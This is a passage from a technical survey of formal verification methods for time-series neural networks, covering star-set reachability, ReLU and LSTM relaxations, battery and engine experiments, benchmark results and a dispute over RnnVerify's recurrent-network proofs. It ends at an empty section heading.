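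Tran and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two neurons that can each take any value from −1 to 1, so their possible values form a square. Splitting on the first neuron keeps the right half of the square and flattens the left half onto a vertical line. Splitting both parts on the second neuron gives four pieces: the square from 0 to 1, two of its edges and the corner at the origin.

The number of stars can double at every undecided neuron, so a network with $N$ neurons may need up to $2^N$ stars, though in practice it usually needs far fewer. The team ran its main tests on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. For a safety property that one of these networks violated, the analysis ended with 421 stars, 60 of which reached the unsafe region. Every star keeps the predicate variables of the input set, so the team could apply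 the constraints of those 60 stars to the original inputs. This took about a second and produced the complete set of inputs that violate the property, whereas an attack typically finds one at a time.

The exact method had more trouble with large inputs. For an image classifier with 784 inputs and 140 neurons, it proved robustness to changes of up to 0.0058 per pixel but ran out of memory at larger bounds. It reached the one-hour time limit on four bigger image networks. An engine recording has 510 readings, so it is closer in size to the image problem than to ACAS Xu.

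### The triangle relaxation

A relaxation avoids splitting by accepting an over-approximation. Suppose a neuron's input $y$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. The verifier introduces a new predicate variable $z$ for the neuron's output and requires

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge y, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(y - l)}{u - l}.$$

With $y$ on the horizontal axis and $z$ on the vertical axis, these three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. The two lower sides are the ReLU function. The third side is the straight line between the function's end points, and the region between that line and the function is approximation error. No smaller convex region contains the function between $l$ and $u$, so a tighter enclosure of this neuron would again require a split.

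For the noisy difference $y_2$, with $l = -0.1$ and $u = 0.3$, the upper line is $z \le 0.75\,(y_2 + 0.1)$. Without noise, $y_2 = 0.1$ and the true output is also 0.1, but the triangle allows values from 0.1 to 0.15. The gap is widest at $y_2 = 0$, where the true output is 0 and the triangle allows up to 0.075. The range of $z$ alone, 0 to 0.3, is still correct. The error matters only when a later layer combines $z$ with other quantities that depend on the same readings.

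Each undecided neuron, meaning one whose input can take both signs, adds one variable and three constraints, so the star set grows steadily but does not split into several sets. The linear programs still become slower to solve from layer to layer, and wider noise makes this worse because it leaves more neurons undecided.

There are two simpler alternatives to the three inequalities. One, known from the verifier DeepPoly, keeps only one of the two lower inequalities. The other encloses the ReLU function in a parallelogram, which gives a zonotope, a simpler kind of set whose bounds need no linear programming. Tran and colleagues compared the methods on 17 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a safety property, all of which the exact method had proved safe. The relaxed star sets, which keep both lower inequalities, proved 14 of them, the DeepPoly relaxation 6 and the zonotopes 5. Zonotopes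 took about a tenth of a second or less, while the other two usually took around six seconds, so keeping the second lower inequality added little time.

### From the output star to a verdict

The last layer yields a star set of class scores. Let $c_k$ be the centre's entry for class $k$ and $v_{i,k}$ the corresponding entry of the $i$-th basis vector. To bound the score difference for a rival class $j$, the verifier solves

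$$\min_{C\alpha \le d} \;\; (c_k - c_j) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(v_{i,k} - v_{i,j}).$$

In the earlier example with scores $3 + 2\alpha$ and $2 + 2\alpha$, the centre is $(3,2)$ and the only basis vector is $(2,2)$. The two entries of the basis vector cancel when the second score is subtracted from the first, so the minimum difference is 1 and the proof succeeds.

For a regression network, the verifier computes the smallest and largest output instead. After exact splitting, it repeats the check for each star. With relaxed stars, the check can also fail because of a point that lies in a triangle but not on the activation function's graph.

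### Recordings of any length

A fully connected layer in these time-series networks applies one weight matrix to each time step separately, so 30 columns go in and 30 come out. A convolutional layer also uses the same weights at every position. With filter length $k$, spacing $D$ between the readings that the filter combines, and $p$ added zeros in total, a recording of length $T$ becomes one of length

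$$T' = T + p - D\,(k-1)$$

if the filter moves one step at a time. With $k = 3$, $D = 1$ and two added zeros, the length does not change. None of the weights depends on $T$. The same layer, and the same rule for its star set, therefore work for 30 steps or 300, with correspondingly longer centres and basis vectors.

Pal and colleagues extended NNV to handle layers that accept time series of any length. They contrast this with earlier work that cut recordings into fixed-size windows, which requires preprocessing and experiments to find a suitable size. The rest of the network must also accept any length, so it can average over time but cannot include a layer with a separate weight for every time step.

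Each run still covers only recordings of the length it was given. Longer recordings also take more computation when every reading has its own noise variable. An engine recording of 30 steps has 510 of these variables, and one of 300 steps has 5,100.

### The battery experiment

Pal and colleagues tested this method on two regression networks, so neither experiment shows that a classifier is robust. The first network estimates a battery's charge from voltage, current, temperature, average voltage and average current. They trained it on a driving cycle recorded at 25 °C and tested it on data from −10 °C. The test used 100 consecutive inputs of 30 steps each, and the estimate had to stay within 5% of the true charge. The table gives PR and the average time per input on a laptop.

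| Noise, % of mean | One feature, last step | One feature, all steps | All features, last step | All features, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0.7 s | 100%, 21 s | 100%, 0.8 s | 100%, 36 s |
| 2.5 | 100%, 0.7 s | 100%, 21 s | 0%, 0.8 s | 0%, 59 s |
| 5 | 100%, 0.7 s | 100%, 21 s | 0%, 0.9 s | 0%, 92 s |
| 10 | 100%, 0.7 s | 100%, 21 s | 0%, 1.1 s | 0%, 164 s |

With noise in all features, PR drops from 100 to 0 as the noise increases from 1% to 2.5%. The 100 inputs come from consecutive moments of the same recording, so we would expect them to pass or fail together. They provide much less information than inputs from 100 separate batteries would.

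A second measure, percentage overlap robustness (POR), gives some idea of where the limit lies. POR is the average share of the reachable output range that falls within the permitted limits. It is not a probability, because outputs need not be spread evenly over the range and the range may be over-approximated. With all features disturbed, POR was 73.87% at 2.5% noise, 35.95% at 5% and 17.89% at 10%. It roughly halves each time the noise doubles, as it would if the range widened in proportion to the noise and already covered the whole permitted band. On that assumption, all three figures imply a limit of about 1.8% noise. The limit would be lower if the network's estimate is already off-centre without noise.

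These overlap figures are identical to the second decimal whether the noise affects only the last step or all 30. Pal and colleagues suggest that noise at the final step has the greatest influence on the output. The network's structure offers a simpler explanation. They call it a convolutional network, but the diagram in Pal's dissertation shows only fully connected layers and activation functions. Such layers process each time step separately, so the estimate at step 30 depends on the readings at step 30 and on nothing earlier. Noise in the other 29 steps cannot reach it. If the diagram is right, the experiment contains no information about how errors combine over time, and verifying all steps took thirty times as long for the same answer. (The text of the paper puts the increase at "almost three times", but the measured times are 0.7 and 21 seconds.)

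The averaged features include past measurements, but the noise model represents them poorly. An offset in the voltage sensor eventually shifts the average voltage by the same amount. The perturbation set uses separate variables for the voltage and its average, so it includes inputs where the voltage is too high and the average is too low. A star set with one shared variable would describe the fault correctly and could make verification easier.

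The perfect scores with one disturbed feature are also weaker evidence of robustness than they look. Pal and colleagues disturbed the third feature, which appears to be temperature. In a sample of the normalised data plotted in the dissertation, temperature ranges from about 0.006 to 0.016, and voltage from roughly 0.4 to 1. Noise of 10% of the mean would then change the temperature by only about 0.001, compared with several hundredths for the voltage. The network may be insensitive to this feature, or the noise may have been too small to matter.

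Changing only the permitted deviation can change the result. In another experiment, Pal verified an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, on a signal of 100 time steps with one spike. The reproduced signal provably stayed within 0.0389 of the original at every step. With a limit of 0.0233, the proof succeeded at only 95 steps for the same network and input.

### The engine experiment

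The second network estimates how many operating cycles a simulated turbofan engine has left. It has five convolutional layers, so earlier readings do affect the estimate. Pal and colleagues again used 100 consecutive inputs of 30 steps, all from one engine, and allowed a deviation of 10 cycles from the true remaining life.

| Noise level in the results table | One feature, last step | One feature, all steps | All features, last step |
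|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13%, 1.1 s | 13%, 33 s | 13%, 9.7 s |
| 2.5% | 13%, 1.2 s | 12%, 62 s | 13%, 10.3 s |
| 5% | 13%, 1.3 s | 8%, 108 s | 13%, 11.2 s |

These noise levels come from the table; the paper's text gives lower ones. PR is only 13% even at the lowest level, and Pal and colleagues say that the network does not follow the true remaining life well. Its root-mean-square error is 17.02 cycles according to the dissertation, well above the permitted 10.

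The overlap measure can separate poor accuracy from poor robustness. With noise in one feature at the last step, PR and POR are both exactly 13. The 13 robust inputs account for the whole average, so the reachable ranges of the other 87 must lie completely outside the limits. Since each of those ranges includes the estimate for the undisturbed recording, the network was wrong by more than 10 cycles on all 87 inputs even without noise.

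Only the 13 accurate inputs can be used to assess robustness. With noise in one feature at every step, the proof succeeded for all 13 at the lowest noise level, 12 at the middle level and 8 at the highest. These results are much better than the headline figure, but 13 neighbouring inputs from one engine are a very small sample.

Unlike the battery experiment, this one shows an effect of time. At the highest noise level, disturbing one feature at the last step prevents no proofs, while disturbing it at all 30 steps prevents five. Pal and colleagues attribute the difference to the cumulative effect of the noise. Some of the difference may instead come from the relaxation, since a larger set leaves more ReLUs undecided and each of them adds error. Exact analysis of the five inputs, or a search for counterexamples, could distinguish the two causes.

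The amount of sensor error the network tolerated is less clear. In the dissertation's sample plot, the disturbed sensor's raw readings stay between about 642 and 644. One percent of the raw mean would be 6.4, several times the range of the plotted readings. An error of that size at the last step, let alone one five times as large, would probably have made at least one of the 13 proofs fail. The noise was more likely a percentage of the normalised mean, which is close to zero, so the actual disturbance would have been tiny.

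The run times show why Pal and colleagues left out the case with all 17 features disturbed at all 30 steps. Disturbing one feature over 30 steps took 33 seconds per input at the lowest noise level. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of variables, the 510 variables in the omitted case would take more than nine minutes per input and about 15 hours for all 100. The actual time would probably be longer because the linear programs also get larger.

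Pal and colleagues also checked monotonicity, meaning that the estimated remaining life should fall as the engine wears out. They fitted a straight line to the bounds over time and took its downward slope as a guarantee. The estimate can still rise at some steps even if the trend line falls, so this check is weaker than their formal definition, which requires the output to move in the right direction for every input in a given range.

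### The Collins benchmark

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, supplied a benchmark that specifies such requirements more directly. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) describe its purpose as estimating the remaining life of mechanical components in aircraft, such as bearings. Its three convolutional networks use ReLU activations and are also regression networks. They read 400 to 800 values from several sensors over successive time steps.

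The benchmark has three kinds of property. Robustness properties disturb between 2 and 16 input values by 5 to 40% and limit how much the estimate may change. Monotonicity properties shift readings in one direction by 5 to 20% and require the estimate to respond in the expected direction, so that, for example, readings that indicate more wear do not lengthen the estimated life. Both kinds apply around a particular recording from the test data. The "if-then" properties require the output to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs are within a given range, so they can cover future recordings.

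Tumlin and colleagues ran 62 instances of the benchmark with relaxed star sets in NNV3, the latest version of NNV. They report that 10 instances were verified, 47 were violated and 5 were unknown, at an average of 0.29 seconds each. A commercial MathWorks library, using interval-based bounds, produced the same counts in 0.65 seconds. Taken at face value, these figures would mean the networks fail about three quarters of their requirements.

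Results from an annual contest for verifiers are very different. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), seven tools, including NNV, decided all 62 instances of the benchmark, and each found 45 verified and 17 violated. If the instances were the same, the contest tools must have proved at least 30 of those that Tumlin and colleagues count as violated. The two studies may have used different instances, since Collins Aerospace's script generates the robustness and monotonicity properties from a random seed, but that is only a guess and the gap is large.

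The contest figures are more reliable because the results of seven tools agree and the rules required a concrete counterexample for every claimed violation. However, the 17 violations do not mean that the networks are unfit for use. Some of the robustness properties allow input errors of up to 40%, and a life estimate should change when its inputs change that much. The count is not broken down by type of property, so it does not show whether the networks fail on large disturbances or on basic requirements such as monotonicity.

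In the contest, NNV combined relaxed and exact analysis. It first tried sample inputs in search of a counterexample. If it found none, it computed relaxed star sets, then a tighter approximation, and used exact splitting only if the earlier steps were inconclusive. nnenum, another of the seven tools, also relies on star sets and solved all 62 instances without a graphics processor. The robustness instances probably suit this approach because at most 16 input values can change, so a star set starts with no more than 16 predicate variables even though the network takes up to 800 values.

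## Recurrent networks: reachable sets from one time step to the next

In a convolutional network, a bound that is slightly too wide passes through a few more layers and then reaches the output. A simple recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so any excess width in the bounds on one hidden state carries over into the bounds on the next. Over a long recording, this can happen hundreds of times.

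### How errors feed back

Sometimes the range of a hidden state grows because the network really does amplify noise. Take a network with a single hidden unit,

$$h_t = \max(0,\; w\,h_{t-1} + x_t),$$

and suppose that each reading is wrong by at most 0.01 and that the unit always stays positive. After 20 steps, the hidden state can be wrong by

$$0.01\,(1 + w + w^2 + \dots + w^{19}).$$

This is just under 0.02 for $w = 0.5$, but 0.2 for $w = 1$ and 0.57 for $w = 1.1$. Errors this large can occur, so no sound verifier can report a smaller range.

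The range can also grow, or fail to shrink, because the verifier loses track of dependence. Suppose two hidden units follow

$$p_t = 0.5\,p_{t-1} - 0.5\,q_{t-1} + 2, \qquad q_t = 0.5\,p_{t-1} + 0.5\,q_{t-1},$$

and each starts anywhere between 1 and 3. Both stay positive, so ReLU has no effect. After one step, interval arithmetic again gives 1 to 3 for each unit, which is correct for each unit separately. But $p_t = 3$ requires $p_{t-1} = 3$ and $q_{t-1} = 1$, and then $q_t$ is exactly 2. The box also contains the point (3, 3), which cannot occur. The next step starts from this box and produces the same box again, however long the recording is. The true range halves every two steps. After 20 steps both units are within 0.001 of 2, while interval arithmetic still puts them anywhere between 1 and 3. A star set with one predicate variable for each starting value gives the true range.

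### Unrolling the network

One way to deal with recurrence is to remove it. For a fixed number of steps, a recurrent network is equivalent to an ordinary feed-forward network that contains one copy of the update per step. With $w = 0.5$ and a hidden state that starts at zero, two steps of the network above give

$$h_2 = \max\big(0,\; 0.5\,\max(0, x_1) + x_2\big),$$

a network with two layers whose second reading enters at the second layer.

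Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, proved this equivalence and used it in their tool, RNSVerify. The tool turns the unrolled network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be integers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. A solver then searches for an input that violates the property. The method is sound and complete for the chosen number of steps.

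Akintunde and colleagues tested the method on a controller that tries to keep a pendulum upright, not on a classifier. The controller has 16 hidden units and reads the pendulum's angle and angular velocity at each step. The program had 273 variables for one step. For eight steps, it had 4,970 if the unrolled network carried the raw readings forward until they were needed, and 11,130 if it multiplied them all by the input weights at the start, because the multiplication turns each pair of readings into 16 values that the network must carry. On one eight-step query, the solver took 693 seconds with the larger program and 0.7 seconds with the smaller one.

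A controller acts at every step, so its program contains a separate unrolled network for each action, while a classifier that reports a class only at the end needs just one. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, report that unrolling $n$ recurrent units over $T$ steps adds $(T-1)\,n$ neurons. This number grows only linearly with $T$, but each added neuron can double the number of on-off combinations for the solver to consider. When they ran RNSVerify on a 180-step query about a small classifier, it had not finished after 24 hours.

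### The hidden-state star

Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, extended star sets to recurrent networks with ReLU activations. Their method computes the reachable set of each hidden state from the one before it, without building the unrolled network. The update is

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b),$$

and the verifier begins each step with one star set for $h_{t-1}$ and another for the disturbed measurements $x_t$. It then does the following.

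1. It applies the affine map $W h_{t-1} + b$ to the old hidden-state star.
2. It multiplies the input star by $U$ and forms the Minkowski sum of the two stars, which contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. The two centres add up. The new star keeps the basis vectors, predicate variables and constraints of both.
3. It applies ReLU to one neuron after another and splits the star wherever a neuron's sign is undecided.

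Each time step adds one predicate variable for each noisy measurement and removes none. With 40 noisy values per step, the star has 800 variables after 20 steps. Exact splitting adds constraints but no new variables, so every point in the final star still corresponds to a particular disturbance of the original sequence.

A small example shows why the old variables matter. Let $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with $h_0 = 0$, and let both readings lie between 0.9 and 1.1:

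$$x_1 = 1 + \alpha_1, \qquad x_2 = 1 + \alpha_2, \qquad -0.1 \le \alpha_1, \alpha_2 \le 0.1.$$

The sums stay positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the hidden states are

$$h_1 = 1 + \alpha_1, \qquad h_2 = 1.5 + 0.5\,\alpha_1 + \alpha_2.$$

Suppose the output is $h_2 - 0.5\,h_1$, which a network can compute if another hidden unit stores the previous value. In the star set, $\alpha_1$ cancels and leaves $1 + \alpha_2$, so the output lies in $[0.9, 1.1]$. Interval arithmetic keeps only the ranges of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are $[0.9, 1.1]$ and $[1.35, 1.65]$. Subtracting $[0.45, 0.55]$ from the range of $h_2$ gives $[0.8, 1.2]$, which is twice as wide as the true range.

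The Minkowski sum combines every disturbance at step $t$ with every earlier one. This is right for a box, in which each reading has its own variable, but not for a constant offset. If both readings in the example contain the same $\alpha$, then $h_2 = 1.5 + 1.5\,\alpha$, and $h_2 - 1.5\,h_1$ is always 0. The Minkowski sum would use a new variable for the second reading, giving a range from −0.2 to 0.2, which is sound but not exact. To keep the result exact, the verifier has to add the two basis vectors that belong to $\alpha$ instead of listing them separately. Tran and colleagues define only disturbances that affect each step independently, so their algorithm would need this change to treat offset and drift exactly.

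### A ReLU that splits

Now let a third reading be $x_3 = -0.7 + \alpha_3$, with the same bound of 0.1 on $\alpha_3$. Before ReLU, the hidden unit has the value

$$y_3 = 0.5\,h_2 + x_3 = 0.05 + 0.25\,\alpha_1 + 0.5\,\alpha_2 + \alpha_3,$$

which ranges from −0.125 to 0.225. The exact method splits the star. One part has the extra constraint $y_3 \ge 0$ and the hidden state $h_3 = y_3$. The other has $y_3 \le 0$ and $h_3 = 0$. The new constraints involve noise from all three steps, so a combination of early errors that was harmless until now can decide which of the two stars a sequence belongs to.

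The verifier has to continue with both stars. Neither splits again if the fourth reading is close to 1, but both split if it is close to 0, giving four stars.

The relaxed method keeps a single star and encloses the ReLU in a triangle. At $y_3 = 0.05$, the value without noise, the triangle allows $h_3$ to be as large as 0.1125, which is 0.0625 above the exact value. Half of this error enters the next step and a quarter enters the step after that, so the error shrinks in this example. With a recurrent weight above 1, it would grow.

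If every neuron splits every star at every step, a network with $n$ hidden units has

$$2^{Tn}$$

hidden-state stars after $T$ steps. For one unit and 20 steps, that is about a million. For eight units it is a number with 49 digits. An unrolled network has the same $Tn$ neurons, each either on or off, so star sets do not improve on the worst case. Any advantage has to come from how seldom neurons actually change sign, and from how cheaply the verifier can rule out a split. For most neurons, Tran and colleagues don't need a linear program to do this. They first estimate a neuron's range from the limits on the predicate variables alone, which is often enough to show that its sign is fixed.

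### Exact analysis of a small speaker classifier

The experiments use speaker-recognition classifiers that Jacoby and colleagues had trained on VCTK, a collection of English speech, to choose among 20 speakers from 40 input values per time step. The test inputs were 25 random vectors rather than speech, with each vector repeated at every step for sequences of 2 to 20 steps. The perturbation set allowed each value to change by up to 0.01, independently at every step, a bound that Jacoby and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily. Tran and colleagues reused the networks, the inputs and the bound.

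They ran the exact method on a small network with one hidden layer, which Jacoby and colleagues had trained separately because RNSVerify could not handle the other networks. At 20 steps, the exact method was on average about ten times faster than RNSVerify. Inputs differed enormously in difficulty, as these five show.

| Input | Stars, 5 steps | Stars, 10 steps | Stars, 15 steps | Stars, 20 steps | Time, 20 steps |
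|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 s |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 0.9 s |
| 10 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 22 s |
| 21 | 2 | 26 | 288 | 3,194 | 162 s |
| 24 | 3 | 34 | 377 | 4,181 | 378 s |

Ten of the 25 inputs had only one star at each of these four lengths. Inputs 21 and 24 together took 87% of the total time at 20 steps, so the average speed-up depends heavily on those two.

The star counts for input 24 are all Fibonacci numbers, from the sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. This pattern would arise if, after each split, one of the two stars split again at the next step and the other a step later, so that the number of stars grew by a factor of about 1.62 per step. The counts for input 10 fit a doubling every two steps. Both rates are far below the worst case but still exponential. If the pattern for input 24 continued, there would be 63 million stars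 at 40 steps. The run time for this input rose about twentyfold every five steps, and at that rate 25 steps would take around two hours and 30 steps nearly two days.

The method found 4 inputs not robust at 5 steps, 9 at 10, 6 at 15 and 12 at 20. The number can fall as well as rise with more steps because the property concerns only the class after the last step. Input 8, for example, was not robust at 5 steps but was robust at 10, 15 and 20. A proof for one length therefore does not guarantee robustness for a shorter version of the same recording.

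### The disputed RnnVerify results

These results contradict the earlier study by Jacoby and colleagues, who reported that RNSVerify and their own tool, RnnVerify, both proved the same small network robust for every query. RnnVerify avoids unrolling by bounding the hidden states with functions of time. Tran and colleagues found 12 counterexamples among 25 inputs at 20 steps. When they raised the noise bound in RnnVerify from 0.01 to 1, it still reported all 25 inputs as robust.

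Part of the disagreement could arise because the two teams checked different properties. Jacoby and colleagues compared the winning class only with the class that came second on the undisturbed input, while Tran and colleagues required that the winning class not change. If the undisturbed scores are 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8, a disturbance might lift the third class above the first while the second stays below the first. RnnVerify's query would then have no solution, although the input is not robust. But this would have to happen for all 12 inputs, which is unlikely because the second class usually has the smallest gap to close. It is also hard to believe that the second class overtakes the first on none of 25 inputs when the noise is a hundred times larger.

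A fault in RnnVerify is the more likely explanation, but it does not explain why RNSVerify, which is supposed to be complete, gave the same answers according to Jacoby and colleagues. Tran and colleagues report the running times of RNSVerify but not its verdicts. Their relaxed method returned "unknown" for the inputs that their exact method found not robust. These results are consistent with each other, but both methods belong to the same software and could share an error.

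Anyone with the network can check a counterexample by feeding in the disturbed sequence and reading off the class. Tran and colleagues plot the output ranges for one set of counterexamples, in which class 10 can overtake class 1. Publishing one sequence from that set, with its scores, would settle that case. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz do not appear to have published a reply. They attribute a few irregular results on larger networks to numerical instability in the solver or the verification tool, so rounding errors are one possible cause. Until someone resolves the question, RnnVerify's "robust" verdicts are weak evidence, at least for this small network.

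### Relaxed analysis of six larger networks

The main comparison used six larger networks, each with about 220 neurons. Their names give the number of units in each recurrent layer, so $N_{4,2}$ has four in the first and two in the second. In each network, five non-recurrent layers of 32 neurons follow. $N_{2,0}$ has a single recurrent layer with two units, but it differs from the small network in the exact experiment, which lacks the five extra layers.

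Testing the six networks on 25 inputs at 19 sequence lengths gives 2,850 queries. The relaxed star method proved robustness in 2,463 of them, or 86%. A faster variant, which bounds the neurons using only the quick estimates and no linear programs, proved it in 1,978, or 69%.

Tran and colleagues report 2,191 proofs for RnnVerify in their text, but the counts for individual networks in their tables add up to 1,918. Jacoby and colleagues reported 1,919 in the original study, so 2,191 is almost certainly an error. With the corrected figure, the relaxed star method proved about 28% more queries than RnnVerify, not 12.5% more, as Tran and colleagues state.

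The total does not show the large differences between networks. The table gives the number of inputs, out of 25, proved robust at 20 steps and the average time per input.

| Network | RnnVerify | Relaxed stars | Relaxed stars, quick estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N_{2,0}$ | 25, 5.0 s | 23, 0.08 s | 23, 0.05 s |
| $N_{2,2}$ | 25, 8.3 s | 9, 92 s | 6, 0.28 s |
| $N_{4,0}$ | 12, 151 s | 25, 0.13 s | 24, 0.05 s |
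| $N_{4,2}$ | 15, 14 s | 18, 14 s | 15, 0.33 s |
| $N_{4,4}$ | 8, 2.6 s | 21, 509 s | 12, 0.43 s |
| $N_{8,0}$ | 2, 14 s | 17, 11 s | 9, 0.07 s |

On $N_{2,0}$ and $N_{2,2}$, RnnVerify reported more proofs than the star method. Given the dispute, some of these may be wrong, but the difference could also come from how the two methods handle ReLUs. RnnVerify approximates only the recurrent part and passes the rest of the network to Marabou, which treats each ReLU exactly. The star method relaxes every undecided neuron, including those in the five ordinary layers. On $N_{2,2}$, the star method proved 23 inputs robust at 5 steps but only 9 at 20 steps. An exact analysis of the 16 inputs left unproved at 20 steps would show whether they are vulnerable or the relaxation is too loose.

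A second recurrent layer makes the relaxed method much slower. At 20 steps, it took 0.13 seconds on $N_{4,0}$ and more than eight minutes on $N_{4,4}$. Using fewer linear programs does not always save time. On $N_{4,4}$ at 15 steps, the full method proved all 25 inputs robust in an average of 70 seconds, while a setting that replaced about half of the exact neuron bounds with quick estimates took 114 seconds and proved only 17. The looser bounds probably leave more neurons undecided at later steps, which makes the remaining linear programs larger.

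### What constant inputs leave untested

Repeating one vector at every step is a convenient way to make an input of any length, but the result is unlike a voice or any other sensor signal. When the measurements barely change, the hidden state often settles at a fixed value or into a short cycle. A neuron that is clearly on at step 10 is then probably still on at step 20, and it never splits a star. This may be why so many inputs to the small network had only one star. In speech, the measurements change all the time and can push a neuron through zero many times, at different moments in different recordings, so there could be many more stars. There could also be fewer, because a constant input can happen to hold a neuron near zero, where it can split a star again and again, as seems to have happened with input 24.

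The noise in these experiments varied from step to step, so the proofs cover errors that change over time, but not a network's response to a changing signal. For example, they do not show whether a brief sound early in the recording makes the final class easier for noise to change. The random vectors also do not belong to any speaker, so nobody can check whether the class that the network keeps is correct.

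The experiment is also narrower than its 2,850 queries make it look, because they consist of 150 pairs of a network and an input, each repeated at 19 lengths. An input far from any class boundary can contribute 19 proofs.

Tests on recorded speech would be more informative, even with fewer inputs, but they would involve sequences longer than twenty steps. At that length, the exact method already took over six minutes on its hardest input, using a network that Jacoby and colleagues had deliberately kept small.

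### Exact sets without a growing list

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid the growing list of stars by using a hybrid zonotope, a set described by continuous variables between −1 and 1 and binary variables equal to −1 or 1. Each undecided ReLU adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three constraints. The binary variable selects one of the two linear pieces of the ReLU function, so a single hybrid zonotope can represent what would otherwise take many stars. Its description grows in proportion to the number of undecided neurons, so 20 of them add 20 binary variables, whereas the list could grow to a million stars.

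Finding the smallest score difference over such a set is still difficult because it is again a mixed-integer program. In the worst case, the solver has to go through every combination that the star method would have listed. But solvers can often discard large groups of combinations at once, while the star method has to compute each star before checking it.

Zhang and Xu also let the user limit the number of binary variables. They rank all undecided neurons, across every layer and time step, by the area of the triangle that a relaxation would use, which is $-lu/2$ for a neuron whose input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. The neurons with the largest triangles keep their exact description, and the rest get the triangle relaxation. Raising the limit can only tighten the reachable set, which becomes exact once the limit reaches the number of undecided neurons. In a recurrent network, the verifier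 can therefore use exact descriptions at the few time steps where relaxation would loosen the set most.

Zhang and Xu study networks that control a system, not classifiers. The output at one step becomes the input at the next, so the new input depends on the old hidden state, and a Minkowski sum would combine hidden states and inputs that never occur together. They instead construct the set of hidden-state and input pairs that come from the same starting point. A classifier with a constant, unknown sensor offset has the same kind of dependence, because the same error affects every step. Their main example is a network with ten hidden neurons over five steps, so it does not show how well the method would work on a long recording.

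Other researchers have kept using mixed-integer programs directly. Hosseini and Lomuscio, in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, developed a more efficient encoding that remains sound and complete for a fixed number of steps. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, added tighter bounds on the neurons and a more selective way of splitting cases, and report that such checks were about ten times faster than with earlier methods. Both papers again deal with networks that control agents. The exact methods also depend on ReLU, which has two linear pieces. Tanh and sigmoid have no such pieces to split on, so a verifier for networks with these activations has to use relaxations from the first time step.

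## LSTM networks: bounding gates and products

At every time step, an LSTM applies the nonlinear functions sigmoid and tanh and multiplies quantities that each depend on the disturbed recording. A star set cannot represent the results of either operation exactly, because its points are linear in the predicate variables. LSTM verifiers therefore enclose both operations between linear bounds, and the number of recordings they can prove robust depends largely on how tight those bounds are.

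### The equations

The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. One step of an LSTM computes

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i),$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o), \qquad g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + R_g h_{t-1} + b_g),$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

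The forget, input and output gates are $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$. The sums inside the brackets are affine, so a star set passes through them exactly. Each hidden unit then computes five sigmoid or tanh functions and three products per time step. A small speech classifier with 64 hidden units and 15 time steps has 2,880 such products.

Any error that a relaxation introduces into the cell state lasts as long as the content, because each later step multiplies both by the forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.5, less than a millionth of the error is left after 20 steps, compared with 36% if it stays at 0.95. An LSTM that retains early measurements for a long time therefore also retains the verifier's early errors.

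### Lines around a curve

Above zero, the sigmoid curve bends downwards. A chord between two of its points then lies below the curve, and a tangent lies above it. For $z$ between 0 and 2, the chord and the tangent at $z = 1$ give

$$0.5 + 0.190\,z \;\le\; \sigma(z) \;\le\; 0.535 + 0.197\,z.$$

At $z=1$ the true value is 0.731 and the lower line gives 0.690. Below zero the curve bends upwards, so the chord becomes the upper line and the tangent becomes the lower line. If the range includes zero, the curve bends both ways, and a valid upper line can start on the curve at the left end of the range and touch it again further right. Tanh has the same shape and is bounded in the same way.

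### Planes around a product

Suppose $x$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and $y$ between $c$ and $d$. The differences $x-a$ and $y-c$ cannot be negative, so neither can their product:

$$(x-a)(y-c) \ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad xy \ge c\,x + a\,y - ac.$$

The other three pairs of limits give

$$xy \ge d\,x + b\,y - bd, \qquad xy \le c\,x + b\,y - bc, \qquad xy \le d\,x + a\,y - ad.$$

These four inequalities are the McCormick bounds. Each describes a plane above or below the curved surface $xy$, and together they enclose the smallest convex region that contains the surface. If both factors lie between 1 and 3, the bounds are

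$$xy \ge x+y-1, \quad xy \ge 3x+3y-9, \quad xy \le x+3y-3, \quad xy \le 3x+y-3.$$

At $x=y=2$ the true product is 4, and the planes allow values from 3 to 5. The largest error above or below the true product is always a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, here $2 \cdot 2/4 = 1$. For a forget gate between 0.7 and 0.9 and an old cell state between 1 and 2, the largest error is only 0.05.

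A star set can include the product as a new predicate variable $p$ with these four constraints, which keep the product linked to its factors. If a later layer computes $p - 2x$, interval arithmetic subtracts $[2, 6]$ from $[1, 9]$ and gives $[-5, 7]$. The McCormick constraints give $[-3, 3]$, which is exact because $xy - 2x = x(y-2)$.

The drawback is that each curve and each product requires a new variable, so every hidden unit adds eight variables per time step, or 7,680 for the speech classifier above.

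### Working back from the class scores

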